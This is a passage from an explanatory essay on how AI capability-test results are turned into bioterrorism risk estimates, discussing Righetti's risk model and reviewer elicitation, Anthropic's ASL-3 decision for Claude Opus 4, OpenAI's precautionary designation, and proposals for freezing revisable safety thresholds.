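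The sixth input, the number of deaths if an epidemic takes off, averages 2.5 million. Righetti reports that expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, but 0.15 per cent of 2.5 million is 3,750, which is already more than 2,000. The reported figures seem to be medians of the simulated outcomes, whereas "expected" normally means the average, which a few very large epidemics would pull up. Someone deciding how much to spend on safeguards usually wants the average, so these figures are probably too low for that purpose.

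### Eleven reviewers and some other mappings

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. They had a draft of Righetti's reasoning and an interactive version of the model, and he advised them to spend about five hours on it. Each reviewer gave a range for every input, saw what those ranges implied, and then gave an overall estimate, which could differ from the model's. They then saw a summary of one another's answers and could revise their own.

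The reviewers' median risk estimate rose from 0.1 per cent without the AI advance to 0.6 per cent with it. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a web summary of the report, presents these figures as the author's own conclusion, but in the full report they are the reviewers' medians, and the author's estimates are higher.

Righetti's figures are similar to the reviewers', but this is weak support for either, because the reviewers had read his before giving their own. He acknowledges that he gave up independence to get better-informed answers. The reviewers also disagreed a lot with each other, and for several inputs one reviewer's range did not overlap with another's.

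Williams and colleagues had asked their experts to estimate directly, without a model, the effect of a similar combination of abilities. The median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3 to 2.3 per cent. The survey covered a different set of epidemics from Righetti's model, so the levels of risk aren't comparable, but the relative increases are similar, at about eightfold in the survey and sevenfold in the model. Again the two results are not independent, since Righetti used the survey to help set his inputs.

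Righetti found only a few earlier attempts to convert test results into risk estimates. One is a 2025 pilot by Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, in which experts used results from a cybersecurity benchmark to estimate probabilities in a cyber-attack scenario. Asking for a probability directly is quicker than building a risk model, but people who get different answers from a model can compare their inputs to see whether they disagree about, for example, laboratory skill or how many people want to cause an epidemic.

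People may be able to agree on a trigger even if they still disagree about the size of the risk. Righetti's figures imply 12,000 extra deaths a year, the reviewers' medians imply 6,000, and the medians of the six experts alone imply 2,000. At his value of $8.75 million per life, those deaths represent a loss of roughly $105 billion, $53 billion or $18 billion a year. A safeguard that cost $1 billion a year and prevented only a tenth of that harm would be worthwhile under all three estimates, so people whose estimates differ sixfold could all commit to it in advance. Some individual reviewers might still refuse, because their estimates varied much more than the medians.

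### What Anthropic said and what it did

AI companies have made promises of this kind. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties sets of safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Levels, to what a model can do. The third level, ASL-3, is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It requires stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model.

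Anthropic put its numerical thresholds in its system cards, which describe how it tested each model. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* welcomed the numbers but asked why the policy itself did not contain them. The commenter also quoted Anthropic's admission that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold.

In the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, Anthropic described trials in which people spent up to 12 hours planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had the model with its safeguards removed, and others had only the internet. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic had registered in advance that an average score of 80 per cent among the people with AI would indicate ASL-3 capabilities. From its threat analysis, it also estimated that a fivefold improvement in a realistic trial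 would mean significant extra risk, while one of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Sonnet's users did about 2.1 times as well as the others. Anthropic left the model at ASL-2, but said there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3.

Three months later Anthropic reported a similar trial of Claude Opus 4, with 8 to 10 people in each group. Those without AI scored 25 per cent on average and those with it scored 63 per cent.

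| Threshold | Stated level | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score that indicates ASL-3 capabilities | 80% | 63% |
| Improvement that means significant extra risk | 5 times or more | 2.53 times |
| Improvement that keeps risk acceptable | 2.8 times or less | 2.53 times |

Every participant also made critical errors. Opus 4 was therefore on the acceptable side of Anthropic's stated thresholds. Anthropic activated ASL-3 anyway because the result was too close for it to rule out ASL-3 capabilities.

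That was a fair reading of such a small trial. If the people without AI had averaged 22 per cent instead of 25, the improvement would have been 2.86 times, just over the limit. The upper threshold could not have been reached, because when the comparison group scores 25 per cent, even a perfect score is only a fourfold improvement.

The other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks, above the 0.8 that Anthropic had set as a sign of ASL-3 capabilities, and 0.72 on the other. It answered 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons better than experts did, short of the 27 required. It met the VCT threshold by beating the average virologist, but so did Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released at the same time under ASL-2. The card gives no method for combining these results. Epoch AI asked at the time whether the evaluations supported the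 decision.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains, however, that the policy requires the higher standard both for models that reach a threshold and for models that the company has not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" it. In that sense the company kept its promise, but it had to judge how far below was enough. The published limit was an improvement of 2.8 times. On Deloitte's updated marking scheme, Sonnet 4's 1.70 times was far enough below and Opus 4's 2.53 times was not, so the effective limit lay somewhere between those two figures. The result clearly influenced the decision, but Anthropic adopted the safeguards because it judged that it could not rule out the risk, not because the model had crossed any threshold in the table.

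By then, caution also had fairly small drawbacks. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had prepared the measures in advance because it expected a model to approach the threshold soon. The measures used a moderate amount of extra computing power and might occasionally block legitimate questions. In his post for METR, Righetti also recommends preparing safeguards early. He wants developers to decide separately when to start building safeguards and when they must be in force, because building them takes months and a trial result may make them necessary immediately.

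He also says that only some decisions can wait for a trial. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards after a bad result, but it cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded. The trigger for a downloadable model therefore has to come before its release.

### Precaution at OpenAI and a dropped pledge

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as having "High" biological capability. A model reaches this level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution because it judged that it could not rule out the risk.

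In both cases a company applied its safeguards earlier than a strict reading of its thresholds required. Even people who doubt company promises should count this in the companies' favour. But the cases also show that the thresholds left much of the decision to the companies, because a company with the same freedom to interpret a borderline result could have delayed its safeguards.

Pausing development sets a company back far more than adding filters to a model. Anthropic once pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Capability evaluations don't measure a company's lead, so under that condition even a very alarming result would not by itself trigger a pause.

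### Thresholds that developers can revise

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a May 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that these policies are voluntary and that the United States has no binding rules for the most advanced AI systems. If a developer can move a threshold when its model gets close, the threshold restrains the developer only as long as the developer wants it to, and the dropped pledge makes this objection hard to dismiss.

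But the people who set the first thresholds knew very little, and it would be foolish to keep their mistakes. No model could reach the fivefold threshold, and the VCT threshold stopped separating the models that Anthropic thought needed ASL-3 from those it thought did not. Righetti's trigger of 10 percentage points assumes that 1 per cent of STEM graduates would succeed without AI. If trials showed that the true figure was very different, he would have good reason to change the trigger.

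The timing of a revision can make it suspicious. A developer could address this by publishing each threshold with a date and freezing it before testing a model. The threshold would then apply to that model whatever the result, and any revision would apply only to the next one. The developer could tighten a threshold at once. To loosen one, it would have to publish its reasons, wait for a fixed period and get the consent of an outside body that gains nothing from the release. It would also have to apply the new rule to its earlier models to show which past decisions would have been different. Anthropic did something similar when it reported that Sonnet 3.7's improvement was 1.53 times under Deloitte's updated marking scheme.

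The developer would also have to say in advance what it would do if the result were unclear. Anthropic could have promised to apply ASL-3 unless the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the improvement was below 2.8 times. With so few people in each group, the interval around an estimate of 2.53 would almost certainly have extended above 2.8. The decision on Opus 4 would have been the same, but outsiders could have checked it against the rule. Such a rule would encourage larger trials, because a developer that believed its model was safe would need a narrow interval to show it.

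A developer that freezes a threshold may have to keep a mistaken one for several months. This does little harm if the threshold triggers safeguards that the developer can later remove. Anthropic, for example, said that it might lift the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold after all. But if the threshold triggers a pause that lets competitors get ahead, the harm to the company could be enormous, and it might abandon the whole procedure along with the threshold. Only someone with power over the company could prevent that, such as a government that wrote the procedure into law or a large customer that made it a condition of a contract. The waiting period would at least give the government or customer time to object before the change took effect.
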